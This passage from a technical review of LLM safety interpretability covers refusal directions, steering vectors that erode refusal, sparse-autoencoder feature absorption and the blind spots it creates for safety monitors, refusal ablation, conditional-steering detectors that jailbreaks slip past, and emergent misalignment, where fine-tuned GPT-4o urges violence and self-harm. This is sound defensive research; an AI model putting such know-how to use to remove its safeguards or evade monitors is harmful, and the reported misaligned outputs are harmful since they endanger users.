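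Removing the overlap tests its role more directly than correlation does. When Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average effect on safety shrank by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. So most of the effect must come from the rest of each vector, or later layers must restore what the subtraction removed.

Li and Kasneci have evidence for the first explanation. They searched for a direction they could remove from the steering vector to restore refusal without losing the intended effect or making the model refuse more harmless requests. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, with and without various attempts to trick the model.

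| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed from vector | Learned direction removed from vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid between 13% and 45% of the increase, while removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it or more than all of it. The steering vectors evidently contained a part that weakened refusal, but most of that part lay outside the standard refusal direction. This fits the earlier evidence that several directions control refusal.

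A strongly negative cosine with the refusal direction is a reasonable warning sign, but a cosine near zero does not mean that steering is safe. A check for strongly negative cosines would have missed all the latents that most often broke refusal in *The Rogue Scalpel*.

### Forecasting by propagation

In Ong and colleagues' own forecast, the effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B can differ from the effect of steering B on A. The forecast represents the steered behaviour by its steering vector, which changes the behaviour, and the affected behaviour by a probe, which detects it. Both parts of the method use only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model.

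First, the researchers train a linear probe *r*ⱼ for each behaviour. It predicts the judge's score for an answer from the activations four or five layers after the one where they steer. They then fit a matrix *W*, the propagation map, that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steering layer. Multiplying a steering vector *v*ᵢ by *W* estimates what the push will have become by the time it reaches the later layer. The forecast is the readout of the result along the probe:

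forecast effect of *i* on *j* = (*W v*ᵢ) · *r*ⱼ

Swapping the behaviours gives (*W v*ⱼ) · *r*ᵢ, which can have a different sign. For example, let A's steering vector be (1, 0) and B's be (0, 1), and suppose *W* leaves both unchanged. If A's probe is (1, −0.5) and B's is (0.5, 1), steering A should raise B by 0.5, and steering B should lower A by 0.5. The cosine between the two steering vectors is zero, so a cosine check would predict no effect in either direction.

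Ong and colleagues compared the method's forecasts with the measured matrix. "Correct signs" in the table refers to the 10% of effects that each method predicted to be largest. The rank correlation measures how well each method ordered a vector's side effects, from the strongest decrease to the strongest increase.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct signs, propagation | 68% | 78% | 71% |
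| Correct signs, plain cosine | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Rank correlation, propagation | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Rank correlation, plain cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Always guessing the more common sign would be right 50 to 58% of the time, so propagation is clearly informative. It also ranks side effects better than cosine does. But its advantage over cosine in predicting signs is too small to distinguish from chance, because cosine also does fairly well on the signs of the effects it predicts to be largest. Propagation has the practical advantage of covering behaviours that have no working steering vector.

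Propagation is much less useful for finding the largest side effects. The 10% of effects it flagged included only 18 to 23% of those that turned out to be largest. Knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering worked better, because some are far more sensitive than others. However, learning this requires steering the model many times. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced the map's estimate with the actual change in activations after steering, the forecasts improved only modestly in the Gemma models and not at all in Qwen.

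The forecasts are even weaker for safety. For the four core safety behaviours, the rank correlation was 0.18 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.23 in Qwen, and these figures are noisy because there are only four behaviours to rank. A developer could use propagation to decide what to test first, but would still have to try the steered model on many harmful requests. A vector that breaks refusal on 5% of such requests has about a 36% chance of passing a test with 20 of them, and less than a 1% chance of passing one with 100.

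## Do sparse autoencoders separate harmful features from benign ones?

Most of the steering vectors discussed so far are averages over prompts, so any of them could contain several features. A sparse autoencoder is meant to avoid this by giving each feature its own latent. If harmful and harmless features had separate latents, a developer could monitor or remove the harmful ones and leave the rest alone.

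Sparse autoencoders find latents that control refusal, but a latent often covers less than its label suggests or includes something the label leaves out. The autoencoders' training method causes some of these errors.

### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary tends to divide concepts more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three latents covered the same text. One was active mostly on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encode readable text.

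Splitting could be useful for safety. A small dictionary might have one latent for explosives, active on text about both bombs and quarrying, while a larger one might have a separate latent for each topic. But a developer who wants to cover the whole concept would then have to find all of its latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, consider this manageable. In Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lower-case l, and both were easy to identify.

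### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a more troublesome kind of splitting. Another latent in Gemma seemed to represent "starts with S" and was active on most tokens that do. But it was not active on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead.

The "short" latent had replaced the main latent in representing the first letter. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting it greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers first removed the probe component from the latent's direction, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect. They call this kind of replacement "feature absorption".

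Absorption happens because training penalises active latents. Every "short" token also starts with S, so a dictionary with one latent per feature needs two active latents to represent it. If the "short" latent's direction includes some of the S direction, that latent alone can reconstruct the activation just as accurately.

Chanin and colleagues prove this for a general feature with direction *g* and a specific one with direction *s*. The two directions are perpendicular, each feature has strength 1 when present, and the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Let *δ* be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The specific latent's direction becomes *s* + *δg*, and when both features are present, the general latent's strength falls to 1 − *δ*. The rebuilt activation is

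(1 − *δ*)*g* + (*s* + *δg*) = *g* + *s*

which is exactly right for every *δ*. The strengths of the two latents add up to 2 − *δ* when both features are present and to 1 when only the general feature is. The average penalty is therefore proportional to

*p*(both) × (2 − *δ*) + *p*(general only)

This falls as *δ* rises, so training favours full absorption. In the proof, the specific latent's direction can grow longer than 1. If all directions must have length 1, a fully absorbing latent needs a strength of √2 (about 1.41), still less than 2.

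Since *g* and *s* are perpendicular, absorption does not require superposition in the model. The autoencoder can mix features that the model keeps completely separate. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. An autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

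Absorption appeared in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders tested, which came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones, so enlarging the dictionary is unlikely to eliminate it. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

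### An illustration with a poison

Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for "dangerous substance" and a specific one for ricin, a poison found in castor beans. Suppose also that the training text mentions dangerous substances 10,000 times, and 500 of those mentions are of ricin.

Without absorption, the general latent is active 10,000 times and the ricin latent 500 times, for a total of 10,500 activations. With full absorption, the general latent is active 9,500 times and the ricin latent still 500, for a total of 10,000. Absorption therefore lowers a penalty on the number of activations. It also lowers a penalty on their strengths, from 10,500 to about 10,207 if all directions have length 1.

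A monitor that raises an alarm when the general latent is active would catch 95% of these mentions. It would do well in a test on randomly chosen text but miss every mention of ricin. Adding the ricin latent to the monitor would fix this, but the developer has to know about that latent, and other poisons may have absorbing latents too. A probe trained on the activation itself avoids the problem, because the model still represents ricin as dangerous. In Chanin and colleagues' tests on first letters, none of the autoencoders' latents did as well as such probes.

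Removal is harder still because, with full absorption, the ricin latent's direction is halfway between the two features' directions, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. The table shows what different edits would do, assuming cyanide has no latent of its own.

| Edit | Text about cyanide | Text about ricin |
|---|---|---|
| Set the general latent to zero | Removes "dangerous substance" | Changes nothing |
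| Set the ricin latent to zero | Changes nothing | Removes "dangerous substance" and "ricin" |
| Ablate the general latent's direction | Removes "dangerous substance" | Removes "dangerous substance", keeps "ricin" |
| Ablate the ricin latent's direction | Halves "dangerous substance" | Removes "dangerous substance" and "ricin" |

A developer who sets the ricin latent to zero, hoping to remove knowledge of the poison, also removes the model's representation of ricin as dangerous, which the model would need to warn a gardener about castor beans. Ablating the latent's direction also weakens this kind of warning for every other dangerous substance. The model in this example has no direction that combines the two features, so all of the overlap comes from the dictionary.

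### A possible remedy

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, try to prevent absorption by building the hierarchy into the autoencoder. They arrange the dictionary in levels and assign specific latents to more general parents. A latent can be active only if its parent is, so a ricin latent placed under "dangerous substance" could be active only when the "dangerous substance" latent was too. Training also requires the most general level to reconstruct the activation as well as it can alone, then the first two levels together, and so on, which keeps the parents contributing to the reconstruction.

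On tests of splitting and absorption in GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs did better than a standard autoencoder and about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design that also trains part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself. The main drawback of Tree SAEs is that many of their latents are never active.

A parent latent can be active when its concept is absent. In one Tree SAE, a latent for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "today", was also weakly active on words like "Republican" and "Democrat". A single parent may also not be enough. Ricin is a dangerous substance, a plant protein and a word that starts with R, and the rule does not stop the ricin latent from absorbing whichever of these features are not among its ancestors. Bricken and colleagues had already found that latents can merge as well as split when a dictionary grows, which a tree cannot represent. GPT-2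 small also has no refusal training, so it is unclear how much the design would help with safety latents.

### Web text and chat data

A dictionary can also lack a suitable latent because the feature was rare in its training data. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large collection of web text, and the other used real conversations with chatbots. They performed fairly similarly on a standard measure, explaining 75% and 81% of the variation in activations on chat data.

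The web-text and chat dictionaries differed much more in how well they reconstructed the refusal direction. For each dictionary, the researchers picked the latents whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless instructions, then combined them to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary to match the direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary.

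Of the chat dictionary's three most important latents, two were active at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless ones. One of the web-text dictionary's top three was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Someone with only the web-text dictionary might conclude that refusal shares a direction with chemistry. The chat dictionary's top latents show no sign of this overlap, though they describe the same model's activations. An apparent overlap between a safeguard and a harmless subject may therefore mean only that the dictionary lacks a better latent.

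Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an autoencoder trained on it to learn a latent for them, while general writing about harm is common. In the autoencoder trained on web text, the latent closest to the refusal direction was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Ablating the best latent from the autoencoder trained on chat data stopped refusals slightly more often than ablating the refusal direction, but the researchers did not measure the effect on harmless abilities.

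The autoencoder's training data mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or chat model. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chat data matched the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. But the experiment used one small model, with one autoencoder for each combination of dataset and model version, and a much larger autoencoder trained on web text might well include a refusal latent.

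### Latents that drive refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal latents in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the ten latents closest to the refusal direction in each layer, estimated how much each one affected the first word of a refusal, and kept the top 20 across all layers. Reversing the sign of these latents' strengths made both models answer harmful requests, with mostly small losses on arithmetic and science questions.

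Yeo and colleagues then repeated the search for seven kinds of harm. They treat the latents that appeared in every list, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal latents, and the rest, which were specific to some kinds of harm, as harm latents. Suppressing the harm latents reduced the activity of the refusal latents by about half in both models, while suppressing a much larger random set reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This supports the earlier evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, with the first feeding into the second. However, the search started from latents close to the refusal direction, so it could not have found refusal mechanisms that lie elsewhere.

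Yeo and colleagues also report that a probe on the refusal latents generalises much better than one on raw activations. They trained both kinds on obviously harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on more obviously harmful requests and on disguised harmful ones. Because the model had not refused the disguised requests, they counted "harmless" as the correct label for them. A safety monitor should label those requests harmful, so the table gives the percentage of requests that each probe labelled harmful.

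| Model | Probe trained on | Obvious requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Raw activations | 85 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal latents | 88 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw activations | 97 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal latents | 83 | 34 |

The refusal latents evidently track whether the model will refuse, so they are useful for studying refusal but poor at detecting attacks that bypass it. The test included no harmless requests, so it does not show that the raw probes are good detectors of harm. In Llama, even a probe on random latents labelled 99% of both groups harmful.

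### Safety latents on harmless prompts

A latent can be essential to refusal and still be active on many harmless prompts. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. One latent in the base version of Gemma 2 2B was among the 100 most active on 69% of refused prompts and 41% of benign ones, and its average strength was almost the same in both groups. Setting it to zero turned 81% of the refusals they tested into harmful answers, the highest rate among the 50 latents they selected for that model.

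Similarly, in an earlier set of 13 latents that also affected refusal, six were slightly stronger on benign prompts than on refused ones, though they were active less often.

Such a latent would be a very poor detector of harmful prompts. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful and the rates above held, fewer than 2% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful. Deleting it could also change the model's answers to many harmless prompts.

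It is unclear whether the latent combines two features or represents one broad feature that is useful for refusing and for other things. The model is also an unusual choice for studying refusal because it has had no chat training, and many of its "refusals" consist of changing the subject or echoing the prompt. A latent that contributes to this behaviour could easily be active on benign prompts too.

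### Safety latents and language

Two sets of latents with no members in common can still overlap, because different latents can have similar directions. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for this kind of overlap between harm and language latents in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer and each of eight languages, they chose the five latents that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified the language. They matched each harm latent with the language latent closest to it in direction and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities.

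For German in Llama's middle layers, the two sets shared no latents, but the average cosine similarity between them was 0.224, whereas random directions would give about 0.02. That comparison is lenient, because latents from the same layer may resemble each other for many reasons. In Llama's early layers, where no latent predicted harmful answers well, the cosines were already between 0.15 and 0.27. The German result alone is therefore weak evidence of a special link between safety and language.

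Interventions give better evidence. Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the five harm latents for Hindi while Llama, Qwen and Gemma models wrote the first 100 tokens of each answer. All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less in Hindi. The average cosine between harm and language latents was 0.52 and 0.54 in those two models. In Gemma, where it was 0.04, the answers mostly stayed in Hindi. Three models are too few to establish that the cosine predicts the loss of Hindi, since they differ in many other ways.

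In an experiment that replaced Vietnamese harm latents with Chinese ones, harmful answers fell by 20.4% relative to their original rate. Restricting the edit to safety latents at right angles to the language latents avoided the overlap and kept the output in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by only 12.4%.

Absorption could produce the same pattern. A latent that is active only on harmful requests in Hindi always occurs with the Hindi feature, so training would tend to add the language direction to the harm latent. The two sets would then share no latents but have similar directions, and removing the harm latent would also remove some of the Hindi. If this is the cause, the model itself may keep harm and language quite separate. No one seems to have tested this, but a good start would be to compare the harm latents with probes for harm and language trained on the same activations.

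### Recovering a safety subspace

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* that SAE latents identify safety features better than raw activations do. They assume that safe and unsafe behaviour differ in *r* features, whose directions span an *r*-dimensional subspace (all the vectors one can make by scaling and adding those directions). The task is to recover this subspace.

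They compare two methods. One takes the difference in means between raw activations on safe and unsafe examples, and the other takes the directions of all latents whose average strength differs enough between the two sets. The squared error is the dimension of the estimate plus the dimension of the true subspace, minus twice their overlap. A difference-in-means vector has one dimension and, under the assumptions, lies inside the true subspace, so its squared error is

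1 + *r* − 2 = *r* − 1

With five safety features, the error is √4, or 2, no matter how much data the researcher collects. The error from using latents approaches zero as the latents' directions approach those of the true features.

The proof is mathematically correct, but its comparison is uneven. A single vector can't span five dimensions, even in a model with no superposition. Researchers can also find several directions from raw activations, as Wollschläger and colleagues did for refusal, and the proof does not apply to those methods.

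The assumptions also exclude most of the problems described above. Each concept must have its own latent, but refusal had none in the web-text dictionary. Latents must respond very little to other concepts, and their directions must nearly match the true ones, which absorption prevents. Features unrelated to safety must have exactly the same average strength in the safe and unsafe examples, so topic, length and language cannot differ between them.

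However, absorption would not always prevent a method from recovering the right subspace. In the ricin example, a method that selects both the general latent and the ricin latent still recovers it, because the two latents span the same plane as the two original features. But if a safety latent has absorbed an unrelated feature, such as a language, the subspace tilts towards that feature.

The method worked well in practice, whatever the proof's limits. Wang and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests using LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes a model along a few directions. They used the latents' directions as the starting point. The table shows the percentage of safe answers and the average score on four tests of general ability.

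| Model | Safe answers, ordinary LoRA | Safe answers, latents | Ability, ordinary LoRA | Ability, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.6 | 96.8 | 0.362 | 0.366 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.4 | 99.6 | 0.350 | 0.404 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0 | 99.2 | 0.652 | 0.670 |

Compared with ordinary LoRA, safety improved in all three models with no loss of ability. The ability tests do not measure over-refusal, so some of the safety gain could come from refusing harmless requests too. Ordinary LoRA also starts from random directions, and any informed starting point might beat a random one. A fairer comparison would start from the same number of directions taken from raw activations.

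## Can a mixed direction be cleaned, or used only when it is needed?

Sparse autoencoders do not reliably give each feature its own direction, so developers often have to work with a vector that mixes harmful and harmless features. They can try to subtract the features they don't want to affect, or keep the vector as it is and apply it only to inputs that need it.

### Subtracting a protected direction

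Suppose a developer wants to ablate a vector *w* without disturbing a direction *v* of length 1. Orthogonalising *w* against *v* means subtracting the part of *w* that lies along *v*:

*w*′ = *w* − (*v · w*) *v*

The result is at right angles to *v*, so ablating it leaves the readout along *v* unchanged in the edited layer.

For example, let *v* be (1, 0) and *w* be (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Ablating *w* would remove 36% of a feature that lies along *v*. Subtracting 0.6 *v* from *w* leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. Ablating this direction removes none of the feature.

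Whether this has a downside depends on why the two directions overlapped. If the unwanted feature lies along (0, 1), and *w* contains some of *v* only because of the prompts used to compute it, subtraction recovers the right direction exactly. But if the unwanted feature itself lies along (0.6, 0.8), the cleaned vector removes only 64% of it. What remains is (0.6, 0), which has the same effect on later layers as a weaker version of the protected feature. In general, the share removed is 1 − *c*², where *c* is the cosine between *w* and *v*, so at a cosine of 0.9 the cleaned vector would remove only 19% of the unwanted feature.

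### The false-refusal vector

Over-refusal is a good test of this method because the aim is to stop mistaken refusals and keep the correct ones. Maskey and colleagues found that ablating the ordinary refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, computed a separate vector for mistaken refusals, which they call the false-refusal vector. They averaged the model's activations on harmless prompts that sound harmful and that it tended to refuse, then subtracted the average for ordinary harmless prompts. The true-refusal vector is the usual difference between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Each average came from 128 prompts. The harmless prompts that sound harmful came from OR-Bench-Hard, a set chosen because leading models often refuse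 them.

The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama 2 7B answered after each edit.

| Vector ablated | Harmful requests | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| True-refusal vector | 93.0 | 100 |
| False-refusal vector, as computed | 46.1 | 100 |
| False-refusal vector, orthogonalised | 3.1 | 65.6 |

The uncleaned vector clearly contained much true refusal. Orthogonalising it kept nearly all the correct refusals but lost about 40% of the harmless answers that the uncleaned vector had gained. Subtraction alone may not explain the improvement, because Wang and colleagues reselected the most effective layer and token position afterwards. In Llama 3 8B, the best candidates for true refusal were around layer 13, while the best for false refusal moved to about layer 24 as they subtracted more.

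The cleaned vector also worked in four other models, though with smaller gains. On OR-Bench-Hard, the share of prompts answered rose from 61% to 74% in Gemma 7B and from 5% to 31% in Llama 2 70B. MMLU and ARC scores changed by less than one point in all five models, except that Llama 3 8B's ARC score fell by 1.1 points. These changes were small partly because Wang and colleagues had already discarded any vector that noticeably changed the model's first-token predictions.

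The gains carried over unevenly to other harmless prompts. On OKTest, another set of questions that sound alarming but are safe, the change ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of six. This may be because, as Maskey and colleagues found, mistaken refusals differ from task to task and take more directions to describe than correct refusals do. A vector computed from one set of prompts is therefore likely to miss some mistaken refusals.

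### Subtracting only part of the overlap

Some harmless requests do share features with harmful ones. After full orthogonalisation, Llama 2 7B still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, on the grounds that this was unsafe and unhygienic. Wang and colleagues therefore added an adjustable factor *λ* to the formula:

*w*′ = *w* − *λ* (*v · w*) *v*

Setting *λ* = 1 subtracts the overlap completely, while *λ* = 0.8 leaves a fifth of it in the vector. At 0.8, the model offered to help but warned that beheading fish could harm their health. At 0.6, it gave step-by-step instructions.

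Lowering *λ* also made most of the models answer more harmful requests. The exception was Llama 2 13B, which answered many more harmless requests at low values of *λ* but hardly any more harmful ones. Its two vectors were evidently well separated already. The trade-off between answering more harmless requests and answering more harmful ones therefore depends on the model.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make up for lost safety by adding back some of the true-refusal vector. The model then answered fewer harmful requests, but its MMLU and ARC scores fell. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to as much as 64.6, apparently because a more hesitant model does better on misleading questions. This fits the earlier evidence that TruthfulQA partly measures a model's tendency to refuse.

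### Which related behaviours still change

An edit is specific if it changes only the behaviour it targets. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), tested the specificity of five ways to reduce over-refusal, including Wang and colleagues' orthogonalisation. They checked whether models kept their general abilities, still refused plainly harmful requests, and still refused such requests when jailbreak prompts disguised them. For the last check, they put 25 jailbreak prompts from the internet in front of 100 harmful requests.

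The methods mostly preserved general abilities. The clearest exception was a vector trained directly on compliant answers, which lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU score by 29 points. Refusal of plainly harmful requests also stayed about the same in most cases, though some methods made the two Llama models 7 to 10 points less safe. But resistance to disguised requests fell by 5 to 30 points with every method in every model.

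The table shows the results as percentages before and after orthogonalisation. An answer counts as safe if a separate model, Llama Guard 2, did not classify it as harmful.

| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe answers, plain harmful requests | Safe answers, disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 → 100 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52 → 87 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
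| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 → 92 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35 → 55 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

A developer who tested only plain requests, as Wang and colleagues had, would conclude that the edit was safe in all four models.

Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that jailbreak prompts make a harmful request look harmless to the model. In a plot of Qwen's activations, disguised harmful requests were much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones were. An edit that makes the model more compliant with prompts in the harmless region would then also affect disguised requests. The plot shows only the two directions in which activations vary most, so other directions could still separate disguised requests from harmless ones. The protected direction came from plain harmful requests. Whatever makes a model refuse a disguised request may lie largely outside that direction, which would explain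 why subtraction does not help.

### Choosing what to protect

Subtraction protects only the directions that the developer has listed. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, reports that a raw refusal vector also carried components related to abilities such as mathematics and coding. The paper also reports that cleaning the vector cut the drift in one model's output distribution from 2.088 to 0.044, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

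Protecting more directions leaves the cleaned vector less able to remove the target feature, because cleaning subtracts the part of the vector that lies along each protected direction. Suppose the developer protects ten mutually perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.3 with the target feature. The cleaned vector then removes 1 − 10 × 0.3², or 10%, of the feature. If the developer had protected only one of those directions, it would remove 91%.

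It may be better to learn which direction to subtract than to choose one in advance. Li and Kasneci learned a direction by optimisation, and subtracting it from steering vectors such as the one for power-seeking restored far more safety than subtracting the standard refusal direction. The cleaned vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect on average, depending on the model. The optimisation used three kinds of jailbreak, and the cleaned vectors also held up against three other kinds, so this type of protection can extend beyond the attacks a developer has already seen.

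The search also limited any loss of the intended behaviour and any rise in refusals of harmless requests. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B without these limits, removing the direction that the search found raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 percentage points. Safety alone is therefore a poor guide to which part of a vector to remove. The learned directions also differed between behaviours, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84, so a developer would probably have to repeat the search for each new steering vector.

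### Steering only when a detector fires

Even a well-cleaned vector acts on every prompt. In conditional steering, a detector first reads the model's activations, and the model is steered only if the detector finds what it is looking for. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use a condition vector *c* for detection and a separate refusal vector *v* for steering:

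*x*′ = *x* + *g a v*

Here *a* is the steering strength, and *g* is 1 if the activation's alignment with *c*, ignoring sign, is on the chosen side of a threshold, and 0 otherwise. An automated search picks the layer, the threshold and the side that triggers steering. Lee and colleagues found *c* by comparing activations on 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with activations on ordinary instructions.

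When *g* is 0, the activation does not change, so anything else *v* contains has no effect. The table shows the percentage of requests that three models refused before and after Lee and colleagues added conditional steering.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

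These trade-offs are much better than those O'Brien and colleagues got by clamping a refusal latent on every prompt. But the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell apart from requests for help with crimes.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compares two ways of steering with the same refusal vector, always on or controlled by a detector. Its main model, Falcon-Mamba 7B, is recurrent, not a transformer. One jailbreak, which makes the reply begin with agreeable words, succeeded 98% of the time without steering and 5% of the time with either kind of steering. On harmless XSTest prompts, the model refused 86% when steering was always on and 12% when the detector controlled it, the same as without steering.

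The detector was trained on those same XSTest prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, which was not in its training data, it wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless prompts, and the steered model refused nearly all of those. In effect, the overlap between harmful and harmless features had moved from the steering vector to the detector. Adjusting the detector's threshold to reduce false alarms makes it miss more attacks.

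Bosco and Srinivasan also tried a simpler rule, which returns a fixed refusal message whenever the detector fires, and it worked just as well. If the aim is only to make a model refuse, a developer with a good detector may not need steering. Steering could still be useful where a fixed message would not be enough, such as when a developer wants more cautious answers to medical questions, but these tests do not cover such uses.

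### When the detector is wrong

A badly calibrated detector can make a model fail at harmless tasks. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested Lee and colleagues' method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. All three models scored zero on GSM8K, where they had scored between 79% and 96% without steering, and zero on a test of harder mathematics. Sheng and colleagues think the detector mistook mathematics problems for malicious requests.

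That cannot be the whole explanation, at least in Llama. When Sheng and colleagues applied their own refusal vector to every prompt, Llama still scored 65% on GSM8K, so the vector or strength they used for Lee and colleagues' method must also have been unusually disruptive. Bosco and Srinivasan had a similar problem when they tested that method on Falcon-Mamba. It made about nine in ten of the model's answers to harmful prompts incoherent, while answers to harmless prompts stayed coherent because the detector did not fire on them. Both groups were comparing the method with their own, and may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors would.

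The harm from a missed attack depends on how the method treats prompts that the detector doesn't flag. In Lee and colleagues' method, the model keeps its usual tendency to refuse on these prompts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) proposes a two-sided rule for languages in which models often fail to refuse. The rule adds the refusal direction when a classifier flags a prompt and ablates it otherwise. This should also reduce over-refusal, but if the classifier misses a harmful prompt, the model processes it without its usual refusal direction.

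Conditional steering also leaves the model's dangerous knowledge in place, unlike selective unlearning, which aims to remove it. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the detector.

### Letting the activation set the strength

Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, combines features of both remedies. It replaces the fixed vector with a matrix *D* that computes a different push for each activation:

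*x*′ = *x* + *a D x*

They choose *D* so that *D x* is close to zero for activations from harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for activations from harmful ones. They find directions in which harmless activations have almost no component and make *D* respond only to those. Suppose harmless activations are (5, 0) or (−3, 0), and a typical harmful one is (5, 2). A matrix that ignores the first number and multiplies the refusal vector by half the second produces the full refusal vector for the harmful activation and zero for the harmless ones. An activation of (5, 0.5) produces a quarter of the refusal vector, so a borderline prompt need not trigger full steering.

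Across seven kinds of jailbreak, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 48% to 92% in Llama, from 21% to 97% in Qwen and from 25% to 98% in Gemma. GSM8K scores stayed within three points of their original values, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered fell by one to three points.

The developer no longer has to name the features to protect, but protection now depends on the sample of harmless prompts. AlphaSteer may still steer a harmless prompt unlike any in the sample, and it will steer a harmful one very little if its activation looks harmless. Real activations also have some component in nearly every direction, so Sheng and colleagues have to treat the smallest components as zero. AlphaSteer's weakest result was on Llama, where it stopped 63% of attacks written in cipher. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt stopped all of them, but Llama then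 answered only 4% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

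## Why can fine-tuning on narrow data strengthen harmful features?

Steering and ablation change a model's activations along a direction the researcher chooses. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, changes the model's weights, and the researcher chooses only the examples. Its effects can extend well beyond what the examples cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

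Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow area can make it give harmful answers in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to make money fast. Its first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

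One possible explanation is that feature directions overlap. If the feature for insecure code lies close to features for harmful content, training that strengthens the first may also strengthen the others. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect and looks for signs of it in five open models.

### How a push on one feature reaches another

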